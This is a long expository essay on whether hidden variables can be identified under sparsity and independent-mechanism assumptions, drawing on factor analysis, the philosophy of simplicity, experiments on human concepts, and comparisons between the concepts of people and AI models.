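Designed systems are a problem for IMA because designers adjust parts to each other. Concert halls were one example, and Zheng and colleagues add cinemas, where engineers position and turn each loudspeaker with the others in mind so that the whole audience hears much the same sound. This makes the loudspeakers' columns hard to tell apart. Gresele and colleagues compare this to the Beuchet chair, a visual illusion in which separate pieces look like one ordinary chair from a particular viewpoint. They suggest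 that violations of IMA may be similarly connected to illusions of hearing, such as the Franssen effect, in which a listener hears a sound as coming from the wrong place.

Design can also produce orthogonality. Some mobile phone networks give their users orthogonal codes so that a receiver can separate signals that arrive together. The columns of the mixing matrix are then orthogonal because engineers coordinated them, whereas the argument for IMA is that columns chosen independently will be close to orthogonal. When there are as many latents as observations, random directions are usually far from orthogonal, so an IMA contrast of exactly zero would suggest coordination.

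### How much damage does a small violation do?

Few real systems will satisfy any of these assumptions exactly, so it matters whether the methods fail gradually. For IMA, Sliwa and colleagues extended the earlier test with random neural networks from four layers to 20. Up to about 10 to 12 layers, the Darmois solutions still had a higher contrast than the true mixing function, so a preference for low contrast favored the truth. (The Darmois solutions also fitted the data less well as the networks got deeper, which makes the comparison less reliable for the deepest ones.)

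This result depends heavily on how the team chose the networks' weights. In the main experiments, the weight matrices were orthogonal, so each layer rotated its inputs and then distorted each coordinate separately. Such networks are already close to satisfying IMA. When the team instead drew the weights from a uniform distribution, as earlier studies had, the Darmois solutions had a lower contrast than the true mixing function at every depth tested (two to five layers), so minimizing the contrast would favor the wrong solutions.

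Sliwa and colleagues also tried to recover the latents, again with orthogonal weights. For shallow networks, the penalty on the contrast brought the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) close to 1 in most runs. Scores fell and varied more as depth increased. Beyond about ten layers, the results with and without the penalty overlapped, though the average was still higher with it. Standard penalties on the size of the learned network's weights didn't improve scores in a four-layer test, so the contrast penalty's benefit didn't come from favoring simpler networks in general.

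Without the penalty, the contrast rose during training. The team's explanation uses the case of two latents. If the decoder's columns are a and b and meet at an angle θ, the penalized log-likelihood of one observation is

log p(y) − log ‖a‖ − log ‖b‖ − (1 − λ) log |sin θ|.

When λ = 0, the last term rewards columns that are nearly parallel. When λ = 1, this term vanishes, and for a given fit the other terms are best when the columns are orthogonal. Ordinary training may therefore move away from IMA even when the data satisfy it.

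An actual bound exists for a narrower class of functions. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, study functions that are close to local isometries. A local isometry preserves all small distances, so its columns are orthogonal and have length 1. Their measure Θ averages how far the Jacobian and its inverse are from a rotation. The learner picks the most nearly isometric of all the models that reproduce the data, and then applies linear independent component analysis (ICA). If the latents are independent, bounded and suitably non-Gaussian, and Θ is small enough, then

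MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where C doesn't depend on the mixing function. Halving the violation reduces the largest possible loss to a quarter.

The proof uses an approximate version of the rigidity result for solids. If the Jacobian is close to a rotation at every point, the whole function is close to a single rotation plus a shift. The mixing is therefore nearly linear, x = As + ηh(s) with a small η, and linear ICA still works on it, with a loss proportional to η².

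Practitioners would want this kind of guarantee, but it is hard to use. The constant C is unspecified, finding the most isometric model is a difficult optimization problem, and even polar coordinates are far from isometric.

Some other identifiability theorems give no guarantee when their assumptions are even slightly false. Buchholz and Schölkopf point to results for polynomial and piecewise linear mixing. These function classes can approximate any continuous, invertible function arbitrarily closely, including the spurious solutions. So even when a theorem proves that a piecewise linear function is identifiable, another function in the same class can produce almost the same data from entirely different latents.

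Buchholz and Schölkopf give an example with two Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear function that approximates a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. In theory, the data determine this function up to a linear map. They trained a variational autoencoder on the data, starting it at the true solution, but it drifted away and ended with a simple rotation of the observations. The difference in fit was too small to outweigh the network's bias towards simple functions.

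They give a similar warning about assuming that functions are analytic, as the global theorems of Simon and colleagues do. A merely smooth function can match an analytic one in a small region and differ elsewhere, and it is hard to tell from the data which kind of function produced them.

The most recent bounds are less relevant to sparsity than they sound. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the observations into three blocks. Earlier theorems of this type assumed that the blocks are independent given the latents, and "misspecified structure" means that this assumption is false. The paper's example is a chest X-ray of a patient who may have lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease and affects several regions of the image, so those regions remain dependent even when the disease state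 is known.

The theory distinguishes latent states by numbers called spectral values, which are derived from the distribution of one block. The leftover dependence between blocks shifts these values by at most κP, where P bounds the size of the disturbance and κ ≥ 1 measures how strongly the system amplifies it. For example, if κ = 2 and P = 0.01, no value moves by more than 0.02, so values more than 0.04 apart remain distinct. When the gaps are large enough, the learner recovers the latents up to an invertible function of all of them. If the gaps are too small, a second theorem bounds the error in terms of κP and the corresponding quantity for the learned model.

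Li and colleagues still assume independence and structural sparsity to recover single latents, and they leave approximate recovery of single latents to future work. In their simulations, the method had the highest MCC of those compared when the gaps were large enough, and the highest share of explained variance when they weren't. But we can learn little from these results about what happens when the map itself is dense. A researcher also can't calculate the bounds from the observations alone, because the bounds involve distributions conditional on the true latents.

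### Which assumptions can data test?

Data can reject a particular sparse pattern. Suppose three observations are weighted sums of independent latents, with every variable scaled to have variance 1. The first observation depends on latents 1 and 2, the second on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. The squares of the two weights in each observation then add up to 1. Each pair of observations shares one latent, so their correlation is the product of their weights on that latent, and each weight appears in only one correlation. Since a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, the absolute values of the three correlations add up to at most 1.5. Three correlations of 0.9 would therefore rule out this pattern.

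Three correlations of 0.3 wouldn't rule out a sparse model, but they wouldn't confirm it, because denser models can produce the same correlations. In general, a poor fit can show that one of these methods' assumptions is false, but a good fit doesn't rule out other models that fit equally well.

| Assumption | Can unlabelled data count against it? |
|---|---|
| The latents are independent, and the mixing function is any smooth function | No, because Darmois's construction always succeeds |
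| The latents are independent, and the mixing is linear | Yes, if no linear transformation of the data gives independent components |
| A particular pattern of influences is sparse | Often, if the pattern can't produce the observed dependence |
| The sparsest model that fits is the true one | No, because its rivals fit equally well |
| The columns are orthogonal and the latents independent | Perhaps, if Galperin and Köthe are right that such models can't fit every distribution |
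| The chosen basis and units are the right ones | No, because an invertible change of either keeps all the information |

New circumstances can break some of the ties between models, as holding one ball still did in the two-ball example. If the second source in the sensor example is silenced, the two sensors give identical readings. This is a change to one source in the true model, but in the sensor model it means that two independent latents have become copies of each other. However, the linear time series where the wrong model had fewer arrows shows that interventions don't break every tie.

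### Thurstone's boxes

Psychologists argued over the same choice long before anyone trained an autoencoder. Factor analysis explains a set of test scores, x, by a smaller number of factors, f, plus an error specific to each test:

x = Λf + e.

The loadings in the table Λ measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the loadings affect the correlations between scores only through ΛΛᵀ. Rotating the factors leaves this product unchanged, so the fit can't determine the rotation.

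In *The Vectors of Mind*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Louis Thurstone (1934) asked how to isolate the different mental abilities. An arbitrary rotation of the factors wouldn't isolate them, so he proposed simple structure, which means rotating the factors until each test depends on as few of them as possible.

To show that rotating factors to simple structure could find real dimensions, Thurstone made up 20 boxes and calculated 20 quantities from the length, width and height of each. These included the square, logarithm and exponential of each dimension, as well as areas, diagonals and the volume. The factors he first extracted matched none of the three dimensions, but the rotated factors matched them.

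Nine of the quantities in the example depend on one dimension, nine on two and two on all three, so 27 of the 60 possible influences are absent. A rotation of three factors has only three adjustable angles, which can normally make about three loadings zero, so a dense table would be very unlikely to produce 27 zeros after rotation.

In 1964, the psychologist John Overall objected in *Note on the Scientific Status of Factors* that such a success does not show that factors are in general the basic dimensions of the things measured. Different measurements of the same boxes make the problem clear. Suppose a packaging firm covers each pair of opposite faces in a different material and records the area, cost, weight and drying time of each covering. All these quantities depend on the areas xy, xz and yz, where x, y and z are the length, width and height. Each quantity depends on one area but on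 two of the original dimensions. Simple structure now returns the three areas, and length becomes a compound of all of them:

x = √(xy · xz / yz).

The zeros in both the firm's table and Thurstone's reflect what somebody chose to measure, and Thurstone already knew the answer when he chose. A second version of the problem has 26 quantities, only three of which depend on a single dimension, and automatic rotation methods did poorly on it for decades.

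In *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005) instead used ICA to choose the rotation for the box problem. Independence depends on how the dimensions vary across the collection of boxes, whereas simple structure depends on which measurements are in the list. If length, width and height vary independently from box to box, the areas generally don't, because any two of them share a dimension. One criterion can therefore fail without the other, and a solution is more convincing when both criteria select it than when only one does.

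### When is simplicity evidence of truth?

Nelson Goodman gave the general problem its best-known form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

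The date in the definition of grue doesn't show that green is simpler, because whether a color's definition mentions a date depends on which colors we start with. Suppose we define bleen in the same way as grue, with the colors exchanged. Somebody who starts with grue and bleen then needs the date to define green, as grue before it and bleen afterwards.

The two sensors have exactly this symmetry. Their mixing matrix is its own inverse, so

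s₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

The same formula defines the sensors in terms of the sources and the sources in terms of the sensors, so which description counts as simpler depends on which variables one starts with.

Goodman answered that we should extend entrenched predicates to new cases, meaning those that people have already used successfully for prediction. "Green" has a much longer record than "grue". Applied to hidden variables, this rule favors familiar quantities such as pixels, positions and voices. The rule is sensible in practice, but it relies on the history of human language, so it offers little help in a new field where no vocabulary has a record yet.

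David Lewis wanted a standard that depended less on us. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble each other, and that we should judge a theory's simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties. Without that restriction, he noted, anyone can make any theory simple by inventing a predicate that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the theory is true. Similarly, one can make any invertible model with as many latents as observed variables maximally sparse by treating its latents as the observed variables. Each observed variable then depends on just one latent.

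If Lewis is right, sparsity in a natural basis can be real evidence. The best argument for this is that a large number of zeros is unlikely to be a coincidence. With ten latents and 40 observations, a rotation has 45 angles and can normally create about 45 zeros. If a linear model has 200 zeros in a basis that the researcher fixed in advance, a dense true model is an unlikely explanation. The argument is much weaker when there are as many observations as latents, because a triangular table can then reproduce any set of correlations.

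As empirical support, Zheng and colleagues also cite work that found sparse interactions in ecological, gene-regulatory and metabolic systems, and they mention that Einstein's special relativity did away with the ether. The biological findings are relevant evidence for biological data. The physics example is weaker because a theory with few laws can still let every variable influence every other.

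The best opposing argument, from Overall, is that even a large number of zeros may come from the choice of measurements, and fixing the basis in advance doesn't help if whoever fixed it already had particular latents in mind. A follower of Goodman can add that nobody has a list of the natural properties. We pick them out from theories that have worked, and those theories used the vocabulary we already had. Zheng and colleagues suggest that fully connected structures may matter less in practice because they are hard to interpret, but ease of interpretation only makes a sparse model more useful and isn't evidence that it is true.

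The argument from coincidence seems sound for measurements that somebody chose without the hidden variables in mind, such as the activity of every gene an instrument can detect. It is weak for a questionnaire whose author wrote each question to measure one trait.

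## Do human concepts have the structure these methods assume?

Even when a sparse model is correct, its latents need not be anything that people would call a concept. Researchers usually hope they are. Lachapelle and colleagues want latents with an interpretable meaning, such as an object's color or position, and Simon and colleagues simply call theirs concepts. The hope could rest on any of three claims about people:

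- Concepts influence one another sparsely, as mechanism sparsity requires.
- Each concept affects few observations, as structural sparsity requires.
- Each concept affects the observations in a direction of its own, as independent mechanism analysis (IMA) requires.

A concept can fit one of these assumptions but not another. For example, rain has few direct causes, but it changes nearly every pixel in a picture of a street.

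### What short sentences show

*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) proposed that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts. A learner should therefore look for concepts that combine into statements that are true, highly probable or useful for making decisions. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) expresses this idea as the assumption that a factor graph is sparse. A factor graph connects each variable to the constraints that involve it, and it is sparse if each constraint involves few variables.

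The argument that human concepts are sparsely related comes from language. A sentence has few words, so it relates few concepts. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves few variables, yet it is enough to predict with confidence where the ball will end up. Lachapelle and colleagues cite this hypothesis as an early inspiration for mechanism sparsity.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because short sentences can describe a dense system. If every pair among ten quantities is related, 45 sentences that mention two quantities each can express all the relations. Each sentence then states a small constraint, but every pair is constrained, whereas mechanism sparsity requires few arrows. Sentences also leave out conditions the listener already knows, such as that the ball falls only if it isn't a balloon, isn't tied to a string and has no hand underneath it. Finally, if people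 mostly choose to talk about simple, useful relations, their sentences will be sparse whether or not the world is.

Experiments on causal knowledge are a better test. In *A Causal-Model Theory of Conceptual Representation and Categorization*, the psychologist Bob Rehder (2003) taught people about invented categories, such as a species of ant, and told them which features cause which. When people then judged whether new examples belonged to the category, they gave lower ratings to an example that had a cause but not its usual effect. So people can learn a sparse causal graph and reason with it. But Rehder supplied the graph, so the result doesn't show that the concepts people form on their own are sparse.

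A later experiment suggests that people assume more causal structure than the graph contains. Rehder and Burnett (2005), in *Feature inference and the causal structure of categories*, asked people to guess a missing feature. If one feature causes three others, then once someone knows the cause is present, two of the effects give no further information about the third. But people judged the third effect more likely when the other two were present. Rehder and Burnett proposed that people assume all members of a category share an underlying mechanism.

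That mechanism makes causal relations sparser than direct links between features would. With four features, one hidden mechanism adds four arrows, whereas linking every pair directly would take six, and the difference grows with the number of features. But because the mechanism affects every feature, the features it affects include all those affected by any other cause. People's causal knowledge may therefore have sparse relations and still violate structural sparsity.

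Sparsity can also explain how people organize a set of objects. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) describes a model that learns a graph of animals from a table of their features, with a penalty for each link. It finds structures similar to those of an older model that started with a list of possible forms, such as trees, rings and grids. A preference for few links can thus replace fairly specific prior knowledge. This is only indirect support for sparse mechanisms, because a link means that two animals have similar features, not that one influences the other.

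### Dimensions that people can and cannot separate

Wendell Garner's *The Processing of Information and Structure* (1974) describes a test of whether people can attend to one property and ignore another. People sort cards as quickly as they can by one property while a second property either stays the same or varies at random. If the cards show circles of different sizes, each with a line at some angle, varying the angle at random doesn't slow down sorting by size. Garner called such dimensions separable. The hue, saturation and brightness of a color are integral, meaning that people take longer to sort by one when another varies at random.

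Judgements of similarity differ in the same way. The perceived difference between two things is roughly the sum of their differences on each dimension if the dimensions are separable, and closer to the straight-line distance if they are integral. If two things differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other, the sum is 7 and the straight-line distance is 5. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the differences to 0.71 and 4.95, which lowers the sum to 5.66 but leaves the straight-line distance at 5. Similarity judgements can therefore reveal the axes of separable dimensions, but not those of integral dimensions, because every rotation fits the judgements equally well.

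Colors also show that orthogonal influence isn't enough to make something a separate concept. On a plane of equally bright colors with gray at the center, hue is the direction from the center and saturation is the distance. As with the ball on the field, these polar coordinates satisfy IMA's assumption, but so do two straight axes, red–green and blue–yellow. IMA therefore allows hue and saturation to be two concepts, although people have trouble attending to either one alone. The structural sparsity assumption fails because changing either hue or saturation changes every pixel of a colored surface.

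Recovering color as a block avoids the problem, and Peter Gärdenfors's theory of concepts starts from much the same idea. *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) defines a domain, such as color, as a set of integral dimensions that is separable from all other dimensions. A property such as red is a region of a domain, and an everyday concept such as apple combines regions from several domains, including color, shape and taste. In this theory most words name regions, whereas identifiability theorems are about axes.

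Gärdenfors also proposed that natural properties are convex, meaning that anything between two shades of red is also red. Convexity can be lost when a block is recovered only up to an arbitrary invertible function. Suppose a straight fence runs north to south across a field, 1 unit east of the centre. The positions west of the fence form a convex region in the usual coordinates, but not when positions are described by distance and direction from the centre. Two points 1.9 units from the centre, at 60 degrees to either side of due east, are both west of the fence. The point halfway between them in these coordinates is 1.9 units due east, which is east of the fence. A learner that returned distance and direction would have recovered the block correctly, but "west of the fence" would no longer be convex.

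### Single neurons and single latents

Single neurons respond along axes that no experimenter chose, so they can provide evidence about axes that similarity judgements may leave undetermined. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared neurons in the face area of macaque monkeys with the latents of a β-VAE trained on pictures of faces. Single neurons often matched single latents, which stood for properties such as apparent age or gender. The match was closer for the β-VAE than for several other models, including a hand-built model of faces and networks trained to classify them. The responses of a handful of cells were enough to reconstruct faces outside the model's training set.

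Variational autoencoders favor orthogonal columns, so the match between neurons and latents is some evidence that the visual system also separates properties by their distinct effects. It is the best evidence of its kind for IMA, but it covers only one class of object and one brain area in monkeys. The match also doesn't show that a neuron and its latent vary together exactly, or that a monkey can use the property as a concept.

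### Picking the odd one out

In the study that produced the largest data set on people's concepts of objects, participants saw photographs of three objects, such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison, and chose the one least like the others. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020) describes this study, which Hebart and colleagues published that year. About 5,000 online participants made 1.46 million choices on triplets drawn from 1,854 objects. These covered only 0.14% of the more than one billion possible triplets, so the team used a model to predict the remaining choices.

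Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, explain that model. It describes each object i by a list of numbers xᵢ, one for each dimension, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.

The probability that people group objects i and j, and so reject k, is

exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

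If the beetle and the bison have a similarity of 2, and the abacus has a similarity of 0 to both, the model predicts that 79% of people will reject the abacus. The fit also penalizes the sum of all the numbers, which pushes most of them to zero.

The model started with 90 dimensions and kept 49. The median object had nonzero values on 14 of them, and Riesenhuber reports that six to eleven per object were enough to reach 95–99% of the model's performance. On new triplets, the model predicted 63.7% of choices correctly. Guessing would get 33.3% right, and because people disagree, no model could exceed about 67.3%. Participants could give most of the dimensions consistent names, such as "food-related" or "red".

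These results are about sparse activity, meaning how few dimensions apply to each object. They don't show that each dimension affects few observations.

### How much of the sparsity did the method supply?

The penalty and the ban on negative numbers help determine which dimensions the method finds. Since choices depend only on dot products, rotating all the lists together leaves every prediction unchanged, as in factor analysis. Suppose people's true descriptions of two objects are dense, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Rotating the axes gives (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). The similarity is 0.96 either way, but the sum of the numbers falls from 2.80 to 2.24, so the penalty selects the sparser description. The method was built to find dimensions that were interpretable and as few as possible, which is what the researchers were looking for, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and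 Brain Sciences' *From fluffy to valuable*.

The penalty also affects the number of dimensions. If two dimensions have nearly the same values, replacing them with a single one, about 1.41 times as large, preserves the similarities and reduces the penalty. Zheng, Baker and colleagues sensibly chose the penalty's strength by how well the model predicted held-out judgements. But they searched only between 0.0070 and 0.0100, so they did not compare the sparse model with an unpenalized one.

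*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) tested a different assumption about sparsity on the same kind of data. Its method used 44 dimensions on average and was 63.8% accurate, while the original method used 52 and was 63.7% accurate. For a set of 36 foods, the new method found 5 dimensions and predicted 69.3% of choices, while the original found 16 and predicted 69.8%. People's judgements evidently don't determine the number of dimensions. Later models, fitted to 4.7 million judgements, have 66 or 68 dimensions.

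Several findings do not follow from the penalty alone. The penalty assumes that large values are rarer than small ones, with frequencies that fall off exponentially. Muttenthaler and colleagues found many zeros and a wide spread of clearly nonzero values in the two most important dimensions. The zeros are unsurprising under such a penalty, but the spread must come from the judgements. The dimensions are also fairly stable. When Zheng, Baker and colleagues refitted the model from other random starting points, about 39 of the 49 dimensions reappeared in any two fits with a correlation of at least 0.8. This stability shows that the data and the constraints together determine these axes, but it can't show that the data alone would.

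People can use such dimensions, too. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applies the same method to videos and tests whether its 28 dimensions are only a product of the model. Twenty-one people who did not know the dimensions rated 20 videos on each of them, guided only by example videos. The similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those calculated from the model, which is good evidence that the dimensions are meaningful. A sharper test would include rotated dimensions, such as a mixture of "animal" and "red", because rotation does not change similarities based on dot products. If people could rate the rotated dimensions equally well, the original axes would have no special status.

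### The same method applied to machines

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the odd-one-out task on two models that are now several generations old. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the pictures. They collected 4.7 million judgements from each model, fitted the sparse method and kept 66 dimensions to match the human data. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier used the dimensions to assign an object to the correct one of 18 categories.

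| Source of the judgements | Choices predicted | Highest possible | Categories predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 87.1% |

All three sets had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, while the language models had separate ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues suggest that people merge some of these narrower categories into broader ones, such as food.

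*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people with VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. A similar sparse fit gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, whereas many of the network's were about appearance. Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret, but a direct comparison showed that they only approximated the human ones.

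The method returns a few dozen sparse, mostly nameable dimensions for people, language models and an image classifier. Du and colleagues also fitted it to several open models whose internal features they could inspect. The sparse dimensions predicted odd-one-out choices about 90% as accurately as the original features did, even though those features were not required to be sparse along the same axes. A successful sparse fit is therefore weak evidence that the system uses a sparse code. The differences in what the dimensions represent are more informative, because the method and objects were largely the same while the judgements differed.

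Some of the human dimensions combine properties that people can easily tell apart. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists labels for the 66 dimensions, including "wood-related or brown", "tools or elongated" and "paper-related or flat". Most wooden things in the photographs are presumably brown, so odd-one-out choices rarely separate the two properties. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* notes that the original model used one photograph per object, so an apple has a single value for redness even though some apples are green. The dimensions therefore describe typical objects, while the variables in the two-ball example describe what changes from picture to picture.

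### Is orthogonality part of what a concept is?

Simon and colleagues instead treat orthogonal influence as a definitional criterion for a meaningful concept, not as an empirical property to check in a data set. Experiments can't refute a definition, but they also argue that the criterion matches how people intuitively distinguish concepts, which is an empirical claim about people. They support the criterion with results from image generators and variational autoencoders, which provide little evidence about human intuition.

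The example of hair length and gender shows that distinct concepts can be statistically dependent without a clear causal link, which is a good objection to defining concepts by independence. Whether the two are orthogonal depends on what changes when gender varies. If hair length stays fixed and only the face changes, the two columns involve different pixels and are orthogonal. But if varying gender also includes the typical difference in hair, say half a unit of change in the hair for each unit in the face, the angle between the columns is only about 63 degrees. Requiring orthogonality therefore selects a concept of gender that excludes hair, although people often use hair as a clue to gender.

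A photograph also doesn't determine a person's gender, since two people of different genders can look alike. A model of photographs could at most recover how masculine or feminine someone looks. The list of human dimensions includes a similar one, labeled "feminine (stereotypical)".

Altitude and temperature can occur in every combination, as the heated room on a mountain showed. But whether their influences are orthogonal depends on the instruments. With a thermometer and a barometer, temperature changes one reading and altitude the other, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, −1) in suitable units. An airfield might instead record the distance an aircraft needs for take-off and the air pressure. Warm air and the thin air at high altitude both lengthen the take-off, so the columns could be (1, 0) for temperature and (1, −1) for altitude. These columns meet at 45 degrees instead of 90, although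 the two concepts are the same.

Two concepts therefore don't have to be orthogonal to be distinct. The rival axes for color and the wavy coordinates on the square field show that orthogonality isn't enough to make them distinct either. Orthogonality is better treated as a useful assumption about some concepts under some measurements than as part of what a concept is.

### Concepts that do not fit

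**Nested concepts.** Every dog is an animal, so one of the four combinations of "dog" and "animal" can never occur. The two concepts are therefore not independent, and they don't meet Simon and colleagues' requirement that they be free to vary separately. Anything in a picture that responds to the presence of a dog also responds to the presence of an animal, so the footprint of "dog" lies inside that of "animal" and structural sparsity can't single out "dog". The weaker condition that permits nested footprints doesn't help, because the proof that uses it also assumes independent latents.

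Both concepts are also yes-or-no, whereas the theorems about Jacobians need continuous latents because they take derivatives with respect to them. *Food, mammals, & countries* notes that psychologists have traditionally used continuous spaces for perceptual material and discrete features for conceptual material, and that hybrids of the two may describe some material better.

People easily move between levels of category. Zheng, Baker and colleagues suggest that somebody might group a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, the milk may go with the wine instead. A single higher-level variable for the kind of thing can accommodate this, with "dog" as a region inside "animal". Any invertible function preserves containment between regions, so recovering the variable as a block would be enough. The learner would still need another source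 for the regions' boundaries.

**Relations and roles.** The distance between two balls is an ordinary concept, but a latent for it is entangled under the theorems' definition because it mixes both positions. Including the distance as a third latent alongside the two positions doesn't help, because the pictures vary in only two ways. The simple remedy is to recover the positions and calculate the distance from them.

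Roles are harder to represent. If the red ball chases the blue one and they then swap roles, "the chaser" refers to a different object, and the arrows between the balls' mechanisms reverse. A fixed time graph has to include the arrows for both situations, so it is denser than either situation requires. A block for each ball isn't enough to represent the role. The model also needs a higher-level variable that records which object currently fills it, and the graph has to depend on that variable.

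Money is a social kind. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle argued that a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept it as money. On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. This didn't change how the notes looked, so in a model of pictures, the column for "is legal tender" is zero. The latent therefore has no direction of its own, and no block of visual latents contains it.

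Records of how people use banknotes would contain information about the notes' status as money. A higher-level variable representing that status could explain why many shops changed their behavior at once. Structural sparsity fits this variable poorly because it would affect a great many observations. Mechanism sparsity looks more promising because the announcement that changed the notes' status acts like an intervention on one variable. But the announcement would have to affect only that variable, and the cash shortage that followed shows how quickly such a change spreads to others.

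**Use and value.** Objects in categories such as chairs, weapons or treasures are less alike in how they look than in what people do with them. The human dimensions include "valuable or precious" and "weapon-related or danger-related", so people draw on such concepts even when they see only photographs. But use depends on the situation. In another example from Zheng, Baker and colleagues, a tomato could be grouped with lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both.

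*Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* handles this by having separate groups judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by attributes such as function and use, or by where one would find them. A use is a relation between an object, a person and a goal, so it has several direct causes, and any change in shape or material that affects it also affects how the object looks. It is therefore unlikely to have its own direction or to affect only a few observed variables. A higher-level variable could represent a use if the data include goals and actions, but a block learned from pictures could represent only the properties that make the use possible.

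**Concepts that differ between languages.** Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue, *goluboy*, and darker blue, *siniy*. *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer et al., 2007) found that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the shades had different names, while English speakers showed no such advantage. The light that reaches the eye is the same for both groups, so no assumption about how color affects pixels can determine where the boundary lies. A shared block for color is compatible with both languages, but a learner would need to hear how speakers use the words to find the boundary.

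Differences between speakers of the same language raise the same problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their participants were online workers in the United States and that a chef might classify foods differently.

### A verdict for each assumption

Of these assumptions, sparse relations have the best support as a description of how people reason, but no experiment has shown that people's causal graphs have the varied patterns that identification requires. The assumption that each concept affects few observations is mostly false when the observations are pixels, except for the positions and properties of separate objects. The assumption that concepts have distinct directions has some support in perception, but little for concepts that depend on social rules, goals or words.

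| Kind of concept | Sparse relations | Few observations | Direction of its own | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of separate objects | Often | Yes, if they keep to separate areas | Yes, unless they overlap | None, or a block per object |
| Hue and saturation | Little evidence | No, both change the same pixels | Yes, but so do rival axes | A block for color |
| Nested kinds (dog, animal) | Plausible | No | No, they can't vary separately | A higher-level variable with regions |
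| Relations | No, each depends on several objects | No | Not in addition to the positions | Calculate them from the recovered latents |
| Roles | Only for one assignment at a time | No | No | A variable for who fills the role |
| Social kinds (money) | Plausible, given records of behavior | None in pictures, many in behavior | None in pictures | A higher-level variable and data on behavior |
| Use and value | Doubtful | No | Unlikely | A higher-level variable and data on goals |
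| Words that divide a domain differently | Doesn't settle the boundary | Doesn't settle the boundary | Doesn't settle the boundary | A shared block and labels from speakers |

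## Would two different modellers recover the same hidden variables?

Identifiability theorems compare two models that fit the same data. In earlier sections one was the true model and the other a learned one, but the proofs never rely on the first model being true. It could just as well be a person's understanding of the world, with an AI's model in the other role. This suggests an argument that people and AI systems can translate each other's concepts:

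1. The person's model and the AI's model assign the same probabilities to the same observations.
2. Both satisfy the same structural condition, such as structural sparsity.
3. Any two models that fit the same data and satisfy this condition have the same latents, up to order and a separate rescaling of each.
4. Each of the person's concepts therefore corresponds to one latent in the AI's model.

If the conclusion holds, translating between an AI's latents and a person's concepts takes few labeled examples. Suppose the AI has 1,000 latents and one of them equals the person's concept, apart from its scale and zero point. Without noise, three labeled examples are usually enough to find it. Two fix the scale and zero point for every candidate latent, and the third rules out the wrong candidates. If the concept is instead a weighted sum of all 1,000 latents plus a constant, finding the weights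 and constant generally takes 1,001 examples, and a nonlinear mixture can take far more.

Two learners can translate perfectly between their hidden variables even when neither model is true. In the earlier example with two Gaussian sources, two learners who both prefer sparse models will both return the sensor readings as the hidden variables instead of the sources.

### Do a person and an AI meet the premises?

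Two modellers with the same information can recover different latents if their observations encode it differently. Suppose one gets the two sensor readings from that example and the other gets their rescaled sum and difference. A preference for sparsity leads each modeller to assign one latent to each recording, so every latent of one modeller mixes both of the other's. A person who looks at a scene and an AI that receives it in another encoding could differ in the same way.

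The second part of premise 1, equal fit, is a problem when the AI's model is finer. Suppose the person tracks the positions of two balls, while the AI also tracks a flickering lamp and a shaking camera. Two latents can't reproduce pictures that vary in four ways, so the person's model fits only if the flicker and the shaking count as noise. Most of the theorems so far compare models with equal numbers of latents, so they don't apply to this pair. Nearly equal fit isn't enough either, because Buchholz and Schölkopf's piecewise linear example showed that models with entirely different latents can fit almost equally well.

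The positions of separate objects often satisfy the structural condition, while nested kinds, roles and money mostly do not (see the previous section). Only one of the two models has to satisfy this condition for the theorem on structural sparsity to apply, provided the other model is at least as sparse and the theorem's other assumptions hold.

If only the AI's model meets the condition, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its latents match the person's. Suppose the AI uses the positions of the two balls, s₁ and s₂, while the person thinks in terms of their average and the gap between them. Changing the gap while keeping the average fixed moves both balls, so the person's model is denser and fails the condition. The gap is a function of the AI's latents, s₁ − s₂, but no single latent corresponds to it.

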